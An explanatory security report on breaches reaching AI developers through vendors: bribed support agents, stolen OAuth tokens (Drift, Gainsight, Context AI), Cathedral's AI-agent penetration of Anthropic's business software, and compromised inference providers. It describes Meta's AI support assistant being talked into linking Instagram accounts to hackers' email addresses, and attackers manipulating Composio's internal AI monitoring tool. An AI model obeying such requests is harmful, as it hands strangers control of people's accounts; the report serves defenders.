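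Most of these statements could be true together. The hackers said they used an outsourced support agent's account for 58 hours, according to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*. If so, they could have logged in to the support software as that agent, without breaking into any company's servers. This doesn't resolve the disagreement over IDs, since Discord says its vendor used the photos to review appeals. If the hackers did query Discord's internal systems, they probably used the link that lets agents see account details beside a ticket.

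AI developers collect identity documents too. Anthropic's list includes Persona and Yoti, which check the identities of some consumer users. A user who fails the check may well write to support and attach the same document, which would put a copy in a support system that wasn't designed to hold identity documents.

### Bribes and shared suppliers

Attackers can bribe support agents instead of stealing their accounts. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, traced part of the scheme to a TaskUs centre in Indore, India, where workers earn $500 to $700 a month. TaskUs said it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information. In January 2025 it laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase there.

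Criminals used the stolen records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. The records did not give them access to anyone's account, and Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says that no passwords, private keys or funds were exposed. Coinbase says the thieves took the data of more than 69,000 customers and put the cost at between $180 million and $400 million.

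The TaskUs bribery case shows that criminals may pay for a support agent's ordinary access. It is not evidence that anyone reached the tickets TaskUs handles for OpenAI, because TaskUs described the bribery as part of a campaign against Coinbase. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

In 2026, attackers broke into two companies that each serve many support departments. Telus Digital, which handles customer service and AI-related work for other businesses, confirmed a breach in March. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data, according to *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* (Constantinescu, 2026). Telus said attackers had entered a limited number of systems, and CPO Magazine reports that the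 company believed its customers' and clients' information was safe. In October, attackers stole data from Genesys, which makes call-centre software. They took it from the company's internal customer database and training system, and the products its customers use were unaffected, according to *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems* (Arghire, 2026).

### AI agents that can change accounts

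Companies are handing much of their customer support to AI. Zendesk's chief executive says AI does up to 90% of the company's own customer service (Tutova, 2026). A bot that only answers questions adds little risk beyond the messages it stores. A bot that can issue refunds, change email addresses or reset passwords is riskier, because it needs permission to alter accounts and anyone on the internet can talk to it.

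Meta, which trains its own AI models, launched an AI support assistant in March 2026 that was meant to "resolve account issues from start to finish", as quoted in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video in which a hacker appears to connect from near the target's home town, starts a password reset and tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the hacker uses it to reset the password. Hackers took over Instagram accounts including the Obama White House's.

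*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, cites Meta's notice to the state of Maine, which says the Instagram hacks began around April 17 and Meta discovered the problem on May 31. Meta put the number of potentially affected people at 20,225. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be smaller because some of the resets Meta counted may have come from the accounts' real owners. The hackers said the method failed on any account with two-factor login. Meta has since disabled the assistant.

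Meta says the assistant worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared AI bots to human support staff, whom attackers can also persuade to give them access. The two explanations are compatible. A more suspicious assistant might have refused the request, but a check in the account system would have blocked it no matter how persuasive the hacker was.

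A human support agent might fall for a trick once, but a bot can repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations until someone notices. If an outside vendor supplies the bot, the vendor also needs a credential for the developer's account system, and a thief who steals that credential can use it without having to trick the bot.

Requests can be hard to judge even when a person handles them. Anthropic offers data exports and account deletion to people who cannot log in, so whoever handles these requests must verify account ownership without a login. An impostor who passed this check could receive years of someone's conversations.

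### Limiting what a support system holds

A developer that chooses not to log prompts still cannot stop customers from pasting them into support tickets. Support agents also need to view customers' accounts to fix problems, and companies keep old tickets because customers come back with the same problem or dispute what an agent told them. Several measures reduce these risks but do not eliminate them.

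Automatic redaction of the kind log collectors offer works well on a developer's own API keys because they usually begin with the same few characters. The developer can also cancel a key as soon as it appears in a ticket. Redaction works less well on screenshots and on written descriptions of someone's illness.

Support software can also remove tokens from HAR files as they arrive, so users don't have to. This may remove information that engineers need to diagnose a login fault, and a filter can miss a token in an unexpected place. Users can reduce the risk by logging out after making the recording, which invalidates the token on most sites. Okta responded by forcing administrators to log in again when their network changes, but at first customers had to turn this feature on.

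Deleting attachments soon after a case closes would help most with identity documents, which have little use after a decision. It would not protect attachments in open cases, and Okta's attacker could collect files for almost three weeks. Discord has also tried to collect fewer documents. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* reports that the company expects to sort most adults by their account history and activity, and to ask only the rest for a face scan or an ID.

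With just-in-time access, an agent can open a customer's account only while working on that customer's ticket. A thief using the agent's login could copy accounts only as fast as tickets came in, unless the thief could also create tickets. A bribed agent could still photograph each account opened during normal work. The rule must also cover service accounts, since the one at Okta could open support files without a ticket.

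## Business applications and the tokens that connect them

The service account at Okta was a login that a program used, but most connections between business applications depend on OAuth tokens. An AI developer's sales, HR and IT departments can easily accumulate dozens of them. In August 2025, attackers used tokens from a single chatbot vendor to copy sales and support records from many companies. In October 2026, a security startup used Anthropic's business software to reach some of the company's internal data.

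### How an administrator connects two applications

Suppose a developer's sales team keeps its customer records in Salesforce and wants a chatbot on the company's website to save visitors' details there. An administrator clicks a button in the chatbot's settings to connect Salesforce. The chatbot redirects the administrator's browser to Salesforce's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants. The administrator enters a password there and passes any second check, such as a code from a phone, and the chatbot's vendor sees neither.

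Salesforce then displays a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it requests. These can be as narrow as reading the administrator's email address or as broad as reading and changing every record the administrator can see. An application generally cannot exceed the access of the person who approves it, but that person is often an administrator, who can see nearly everything.

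When the administrator clicks "Allow", Salesforce sends the browser back to the chatbot with a code that works once and expires within minutes. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token, and the vendor stores both. The server sends the access token with every request. That token typically expires within hours, and the server then uses the refresh token to get a new one, so nobody has to log in again.

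Refresh tokens often last up to 90 days, according to Oasis Security's *The Gainsight - Salesforce OAuth Incident*, but some services keep them valid until someone revokes them. A token may therefore still work after the administrator who approved it has left the company and the sales team has stopped using the chatbot it was issued to.

### Why a stolen token is enough

Passwords and multi-factor checks protect the login, which the administrator completed when approving the connection. The chatbot may need to save a visitor's details when no administrator is available to enter a code, so Salesforce does not require one. A thief who steals the chatbot's token does not need a code either. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, said in IT Brief New Zealand that the attackers in one such theft used "a valid token exactly as it was permitted to be used".

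Changing the administrator's password often does not disable the token, because the token is a separate credential. Somebody has to know the token exists and revoke it at the service that issued it.

Where requests come from and how much data they ask for can still reveal a thief. After the 2025 thefts, Salesloft, which owns the chatbot Drift, told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses. A customer whose Salesforce account accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have blocked the thieves. Without such a limit, the theft can look like ordinary use. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) reports that the attackers' activity often appeared indistinguishable from the real application's and set off none of the usual login alerts.

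Microsoft found that attackers also got tokens by tricking employees into granting them. In campaigns that began in mid-2025, they phoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them through approving an application that the attackers controlled. In several cases they disguised the application as Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk. Once the employee had logged in and passed any multi-factor authentication, Salesforce issued a token to the attackers.

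Each of these phone calls gave the attackers access to one company. A vendor that connects to hundreds of customers' Salesforce accounts holds a token for each account, and in August 2025 attackers exploited one such vendor.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. After the thefts, Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, and published Mandiant's findings on its *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.

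Mandiant's final summary, from the end of September, adds that the attacker looked for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's summary doesn't either.

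From August 8 to 18, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign, list four kinds of record that the attacker queried:

- Accounts, the companies that a business sells to
- Opportunities, the sales it hopes to make
- Users, the employees who log in to Salesforce
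- Cases, the support tickets and staff's notes on them

The first two kinds would interest an AI developer's rivals, since they show who is buying and who might. But Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. The long-term AWS keys were easy to search for because they all start with the same four letters.

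Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and the outlet reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach had affected them. The first number includes companies whose tokens the attacker could have used but may not have, and the second leaves out companies that had said nothing publicly, so the real number of victims probably lies between them. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the campaign had affected hundreds of organisations.

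Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names the security vendors Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the victims. These companies presumably defend their own systems better than most, but the attacker used tokens they had given to the Drift chatbot. Google, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, said it had never been a Drift customer and so had not been affected.

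Salesloft at first said that the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk. Google advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

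On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft later invalidated the remaining OAuth tokens it managed centrally by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services, but customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to cancel the key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

The security company Sophos used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which significantly reduced the risk to customer data, according to its *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025). Its subsidiary Secureworks was also less exposed because it had shut down its Drift account and all the account's connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

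### Three minutes in Cloudflare's records

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published a detailed account of what the attacker did with one token. It used Salesforce for customer support and Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Its account gives these times in UTC:

| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | The attacker tests an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but the token is not valid |
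| 12th, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and lists the types of record there |
| 13th, 19:33 | The attacker looks up how support cases are laid out and runs a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | The attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, studies how staff handle cases, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16th, 19:28 | The attacker counts the cases |
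| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | The attacker copies the text of the cases from a new internet address, then deletes the copying job |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The attacker copied the data in just over three minutes, after nearly five days in the account. Cloudflare thinks the attacker checked the request limits to avoid detection. The attacker later deleted the copy job, but Cloudflare's staff could still reconstruct the theft from other logs.

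The stolen data included the subject and text of each case and customers' contact details, but no attachments. So the attacker would not have got browser recordings like those Okta's attacker wanted, unless somebody had pasted one into a message. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens that customers had included. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

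Cloudflare could do this only for tokens that it had issued. It notified customers on September 2, 16 days after the theft, and told them to replace any other password or key they had ever put in a ticket. Cloudflare is also one of OpenAI's vendors, but its account does not name the customers whose cases the attacker took.

The failed test on August 9 may show how the attacker planned to use the credentials. The attacker tried the Cloudflare token before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, so the token must have come from somewhere else. Cloudflare does not know the source but suggests it could have been another Drift customer. If so, the attacker was already using one victim's records to try to get into another company's systems. Cloudflare expected more attempts of this kind.

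### Gainsight and the tokens from 2017

Gainsight sells software that companies use to track their customers, and the software connects to Salesforce. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used Gainsight's tokens but came from outside its IP addresses. Salesforce revoked all of Gainsight's active tokens and removed its application from the Salesforce marketplace. In a notice quoted in *Salesforce alerts users to potential data exposure via Gainsight OAuth apps* (Paganini, 2025), Salesforce described the applications as ones that customers install and manage themselves.

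The next day, somebody emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Salesforce tokens. Customers had issued them between October 2017 and August 2023. On October 22, 2025, the attackers tested about 250 of them in bulk to see which still worked. From November 16 to 19, they used the working ones to query customers' Salesforce accounts. Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran, gave the company's account of the incident in *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*.

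Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Mandiant and another security company, CrowdStrike, had full access to Gainsight's systems and found no evidence that the tokens had leaked from there. But Gainsight keeps logs for one year and the newest token was over two years old, so a leak could easily have happened before the logs began. Gainsight says its systems held the whole set only around August 2023. It decided to assume the tokens came from its own systems.

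By late November 2025, only about 23% of the 285 tokens, or roughly 65, were still in Gainsight's systems. Google said the campaign may have affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts, according to Oasis Security. Google's higher number may have been a cautious early estimate, or Gainsight may have deleted tokens that the issuing service still accepted. Composio, another company that holds tokens, warns its customers that deleting a connection does not guarantee that the token has stopped working.

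Parameswaran blames the industry's habit of letting tokens stay valid for years. Companies did this because an expired token breaks an integration until somebody logs in again. Gainsight now replaces its access tokens every few hours, uses each refresh token only once, and restricts its tokens to a trusted range of internet addresses. A thief would therefore need more than an old file of tokens to get in.

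Microsoft reports a similar case from June 2026. An attacker broke into Klue, which collects information about companies' competitors, and used credentials held there to copy data from Klue customers' Salesforce accounts.

### One employee and "Allow All"

In June 2025, Context AI released an office program for consumers in which AI agents could prepare documents and act in the user's other applications. At least one employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account and granted the program "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). This connected Vercel's systems to Context AI without a decision by a Vercel administrator. Context AI points out that Vercel was not its customer, and says that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let an employee grant these permissions.

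The intrusion began around February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected an employee's computer or another machine at Context AI, according to Trend Micro. In March, Context AI discovered that an intruder had entered its AWS environment. It brought in CrowdStrike, told the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only on April 19, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens. Shutting down a vendor's servers does not cancel tokens that an intruder has already copied, because Google decides whether to accept them.

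According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it starts, and they commonly include database passwords and API keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back, but the variables the attacker read were not marked.

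Vercel says this exposed a limited subset of its customers, and it later found a small number of additional accounts. Together with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it checked the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. It closed the incident on October 16, 2026, six months after disclosing it. Vercel also says the compromise of Context AI's application may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

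The companies emphasise different mistakes, but their accounts are compatible. The attack depended on Context AI losing the token, the employee having granted broad access, and Vercel's settings having allowed it. A developer could check every vendor it pays and still miss a connection like this one, because the employee signed up without a contract. Companies can block such connections by requiring an administrator to approve each new application.

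Vercel has not explained how a token led to control of the whole Google account. Access to a mailbox can be enough, because many services let a user log in by clicking a link sent by email. Composio, which connects AI agents to other applications and stores the credentials for those connections, says that in May 2026 attackers used some employees' Gmail tokens to log in to internal systems through emailed links (Composio, 2026). They also manipulated an internal AI tool that monitored the company's infrastructure.

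Composio says that the attackers obtained 5,001 customer connections to GitHub and a few dozen to other services, together 0.3% of its active connections. The attackers probably also had access to 5,241 of Composio's own API keys. Composio revoked what it could, but it could not cancel most of the API keys that customers had given it for other services, and it asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI, to look for exposed ones. The software company Mintlify lost less because it used Composio for only some of its integrations and handled its GitHub and GitLab connections itself.

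### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded it a few months before its test of Anthropic. On October 26, 2026, Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT software, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). It tested under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers find and report flaws.

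*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises the Washington Post's findings from a draft of Cathedral's report. According to the article, Cathedral's agents found a way in after running for less than 12 hours, by exploiting weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales.

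An Anthropic spokesperson added that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the search that succeeded. The exact time matters less than the fact that the agents found a way through products Anthropic had bought after failing against software that its engineers write and control.

Cathedral's draft says that the agents reached:

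- details of pay and job offers
- meeting transcripts
- Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, HR and IT systems. It said these parts contained business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. It also said the researchers had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI systems' code or its model weights.

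A recruiter at a rival would learn from pay and job offers what it would take to hire someone. The Slack messages could be worth more, depending on which conversations the agents could see. Neither company has published any of the messages.

It is also unclear to outsiders how the agents got from business software to Slack, because the products and their flaws have not been named publicly. HR and IT tools often connect to Slack so that staff can ask for a day off or a new laptop there, and these tools hold tokens that may let them read messages. The agents may have used such a token, or an account with wider access than it needed.

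Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That compares well with Cloudflare, which learned of its intruder from its vendors 11 days after the first login. But the word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest, and a same-day response may be too slow to stop data theft. Cloudflare's records show that its attacker copied data in about three minutes, after several days of preparation.

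Anthropic closed the paths that Cathedral had found and informed federal officials. It switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed the fixes. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. Cathedral's draft describes a severe gap between the attacks that are becoming possible and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, and calls this a wake-up call for US companies. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Each has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic's product depends on customers' trust.

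The disagreement is partly about what to count. Anthropic points to what the agents did not reach, and by that measure the damage was modest. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice in security research requires. An attacker without that restraint would have read everything available and searched it for passwords and keys, as the Drift attacker did with Salesforce records. Cathedral's test therefore shows the least that an attacker could have reached through those vendors. It does not establish that an attacker could have gone on to the weights, which would have required further steps that nobody has described.

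The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules of the bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and did not accurately disclose everything it had done in Anthropic's systems. If the disclosure was inaccurate, Cathedral's own list of what it reached may be incomplete. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment. Bug-bounty programmes often exclude other companies' software, because a company cannot authorise attacks on servers it does not own, but neither company has specified which rules are in dispute.

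The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. Stamos formerly ran the Stanford Internet Observatory and is now chief information security officer at Cognition, whose AI coding tools compete with Anthropic's. He said the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the connection of outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better. His comments support Cathedral's claim that the weakness was real, but provide little evidence about national security.

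Chowdhary reports that nobody has named the vendors or the flaws. Keeping flaws secret until vendors fix them is normal, and Anthropic says the vendors have now done so. But other companies use the same products, and until somebody names those products, the companies cannot easily search their logs for an intruder who got in the same way and did not report it.

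## Login, hosting and inference providers

After Cathedral's test, Anthropic could switch off the affected business software until the vendors confirmed their fixes. A developer can't as easily switch off the vendors that log its users in, host its websites, store its databases or run models, because its products would stop working. Attackers went after several such vendors in the autumn of 2026.

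### Login services

Suppose Dana works for an insurance company that buys a developer's chatbot for all its staff. The company probably doesn't want to manage another password for each employee, so it uses single sign-on. When Dana opens the chatbot, it sends her browser to her employer's login service, such as Okta. The service checks her password and second factor, then sends the browser back with a digitally signed message that identifies her. The chatbot checks the signature with a key it stored when the insurer set up the connection and, if the signature is valid, logs her in. It never receives her password, and the signed message is its only evidence that she is Dana.

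An attacker who took over the login service could therefore get into the chatbot without finding any flaw in it. The service's private signing key would let the attacker produce a valid login message for anyone at the insurer, and an administrator's account would let them create a new user or replace Dana's second factor. In each case the chatbot would record a normal login. In 2023 an attacker stole a support file from Okta and used a session token in it to act as an administrator at BeyondTrust and create a new user there, without breaking into Okta's login service itself.

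AI developers' staff usually log in to chat, documents and stored code in the same way, so a compromise of staff logins would threaten internal research rather than customers' accounts.

A developer that sells to thousands of companies has to connect its product to many different login services. WorkOS sells ready-made connections. When a user logs in, WorkOS receives a signed message from the customer's login service, checks it and passes the result to the developer's product. The product then trusts WorkOS in place of each customer's login service, so an attacker might gain more by compromising WorkOS than by compromising any one customer.

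Arghire reported on November 4, 2026 that WorkOS had disclosed a hack. OpenAI is a confirmed WorkOS customer, though WorkOS handles data only for those OpenAI business customers who choose to use it. It is unclear whether the hackers reached data from OpenAI or any other AI developer, or came near the systems that verify users' identities.

### Platforms that store other companies' secrets

Arghire reported the WorkOS hack together with disclosures from Northflank, which hosts applications, and Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs. He described all three as part of a series of breaches in which hackers were harvesting AI access tokens.

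Hosting and job platforms attract credential thieves because they store the credentials that customers' programs need. For example, an insurer might use a job platform to have an AI model summarise 10,000 claims overnight. The job needs an API key for the model and a password for the claims database, so the insurer saves both on the platform. The platform must be able to read them because it supplies them whenever the program starts. Encrypting them on disk helps if somebody steals the disk, but much less if an attacker controls the platform's software.

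The breach at Vercel in April 2026 shows how the work of replacing such secrets can spread to companies that never dealt with the breached vendor. AI Stats, a Vercel customer that runs gateway services, replaced its own platform secrets after Vercel announced the breach on April 19. By April 21 it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data, according to its *Security Notice* (2026). But it couldn't replace the API keys that its customers managed themselves, so it advised all of those customers to replace them.

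Besides credentials, a data warehouse holds copies of a company's databases, gathered in one place so that analysts can combine, say, sales records with product usage. An intruder whose login has enough permissions can run the same kind of query and download the results.

In 2024, attackers logged in to the accounts of customers of Snowflake, one of the largest data warehouse vendors and now one of OpenAI's. They used passwords that malware had stolen from the computers of customers' employees and contractors, in some cases years earlier. Nobody had changed the passwords, and the accounts did not require a second login factor, which Snowflake had left optional. Mandiant, which investigated, said that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 potentially exposed organisations. The attackers stole records of calls and texts for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. Mandiant found no evidence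 that they had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

### What an inference provider can see

An inference provider runs AI models for other companies. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the weights. Customers use a provider to avoid buying the expensive machines needed to run the models. A customer's program sends a prompt with an API key. A server at the provider's edge checks the key and forwards the prompt to a machine that holds the model, and the reply comes back by the same route.

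Encryption protects a prompt in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it before a model can answer. An attacker who controls a server where this happens can copy everything that passes through it. Providers also store whatever customers upload for longer jobs, such as fine-tuning datasets, fine-tuned weights, and test jobs with their secrets.

Many providers offer zero data retention, but two gaps in that promise mattered in 2026. It doesn't cover files that customers upload for storage, and it doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive.

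### The Fireworks AI intrusions

Fireworks AI first described its October 2026 breach as a theft of secrets. According to David, its first bulletin said someone had used the company's internal credentials to read settings in evaluation jobs, which test a model on a customer's tasks. The settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

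Fireworks brought in Unit 42, the investigations team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. On November 9, Fireworks said the attacker had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It has not explained how the attacker first got Fireworks' internal credentials.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, gives more detail from Fireworks' update. The billing data included addresses, invoices and account balances, but no card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on October 24, the day it happened, and says it has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since October 25. For some kinds of job, it temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves.

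The dates below come from David's summary of the Fireworks and Uber notices and from the notices of Cursor and Notion.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds that somebody is misusing its internal credentials |
| October 7 | Somebody uses Fireworks' credentials to access Uber's data |
| October 9 | Fireworks notifies Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| October 24 | The attacker reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
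| October 29 | Tampered copies of the Claude Code extension appear in Cursor's marketplace |
| November 1 | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of its data |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have accessed customer data |
| November 9 | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks publishes its wider findings |
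| November 10 | Uber files breach notices with US states |

In Uber's case, if the dates are right, the thief read the driver's licence data a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it, and Uber did not learn of the misuse until two days after the theft. Uber could have cut the connection on October 6 if it had known, but its own alerts had not detected the misuse either.

All three customers trace their incidents to Fireworks, though each has a reason to stress its vendor's role. Fireworks confirmed in its own update that attackers took customers' secrets and datasets, which is consistent with all three accounts. However, David points out that no public statement establishes that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

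#### Cursor's traces and the tampered extension

The attacker went furthest at Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, lists Grok Bot and "all other SpaceX SI products" among the company's own products, which ties Cursor to the AI developer SpaceXSI. Cursor says the attacker did not affect those products.

The attacker used Fireworks' key to copy agent records, which dated mostly from 2025 and came from sessions where the users had not turned on Privacy Mode. Cursor had permission to train models on these records. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not change any files, but some of them contained credentials that still worked elsewhere.

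Cursor says the records exposed fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Even so, the attacker used these credentials to get into some of the SaaS tools that Cursor's staff used. Cursor has not explained how credentials from coding sessions gave access to its own tools, but some of the sessions may have belonged to its employees.

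In those tools the attacker found old source code, support emails, usage figures, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. The attacker then used a credential from Cursor's internal data to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace. A cache keeps copies of files for faster download. Open VSX, the public collection from which Cursor takes its extensions, never held the altered version, so checking the extension there would not have revealed the change.

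The marketplace served the altered files for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of October 29, the code collected details of the user's computer and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Mistakes in the code and the lack of administrator rights on most computers would usually have prevented the attacker from logging in. But the code could still leave the attacker's key and background programs on the machine, and uninstalling the extension did not necessarily remove them.

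Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that Microsoft independently analysed the altered extension and found much the same behaviour. Microsoft also confirmed that its extension marketplace had not distributed the files. This supports Cursor's account of the last step, but the evidence for the earlier steps comes only from Cursor. At most 5,000 users requested the altered files, and nobody has said how many of their computers the code changed. Cursor's first notice listed one affected version of the extension, and its update two weeks later listed two.

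Cursor moved all its inference away from Fireworks, cancelled the key and cut off Fireworks' access to every dataset it had shared. It also replaced all credentials in use in its internal systems, including many it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. It now restricts the network locations from which vendors' credentials work, where possible.

#### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to categorize AI chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. The stolen transcripts came from the categorization work, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

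Fireworks first told Notion that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which Notion found to be artificial test data. Notion still disconnected Fireworks by the next morning and, a day later, deleted everything it had stored there. Neither step could recover copies the attackers already had. Four days after the first warning, Fireworks said that customer data might be involved.

Most of the transcripts had no author or workspace label and lacked the results of tool calls, the material the AI had fetched from other sources while answering. But people name clients and colleagues in their chats and paste in passwords, so even an unlabeled transcript can reveal who wrote it. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had typed into Notion AI during the period.

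According to 杨, Fireworks says that it has no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked from its inference service, and that the service stores none by default. Both companies' accounts can be true if the transcripts were in a stored dataset, as Notion's wording suggests. The distinction would matter little to a Notion customer, since the attackers got the text of the conversation either way.

### Planted secrets and copied prompts

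Outside researchers found worse losses at other providers, including live prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes an experiment in which the company put canary tokens into two million prompts. A canary token is a web link or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is a sign of a leak.

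Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent inference providers prompts containing secrets. Each secret went to only one provider, so Dragos could tell where a leak had come from. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the experiment exposed break-ins at three providers, the earliest of which began in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

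In the largest of these break-ins, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred planted keys for Amazon's cloud. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. Some of the requests across the three break-ins carried the zero-data-retention setting, but according to Moore, a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

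The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched for stored secrets, and tried to create new keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker appears to have broken into both.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where anyone could sell access to AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices and recorded the requests that buyers sent them. One seller, working from a home connection in France, manually tried to log in to servers with passwords from two prompts. A separate service had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to this marketplace without telling them.

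A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. A fetched link alone is weaker evidence than a stolen key, since a program might look up every link in a prompt to answer it. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

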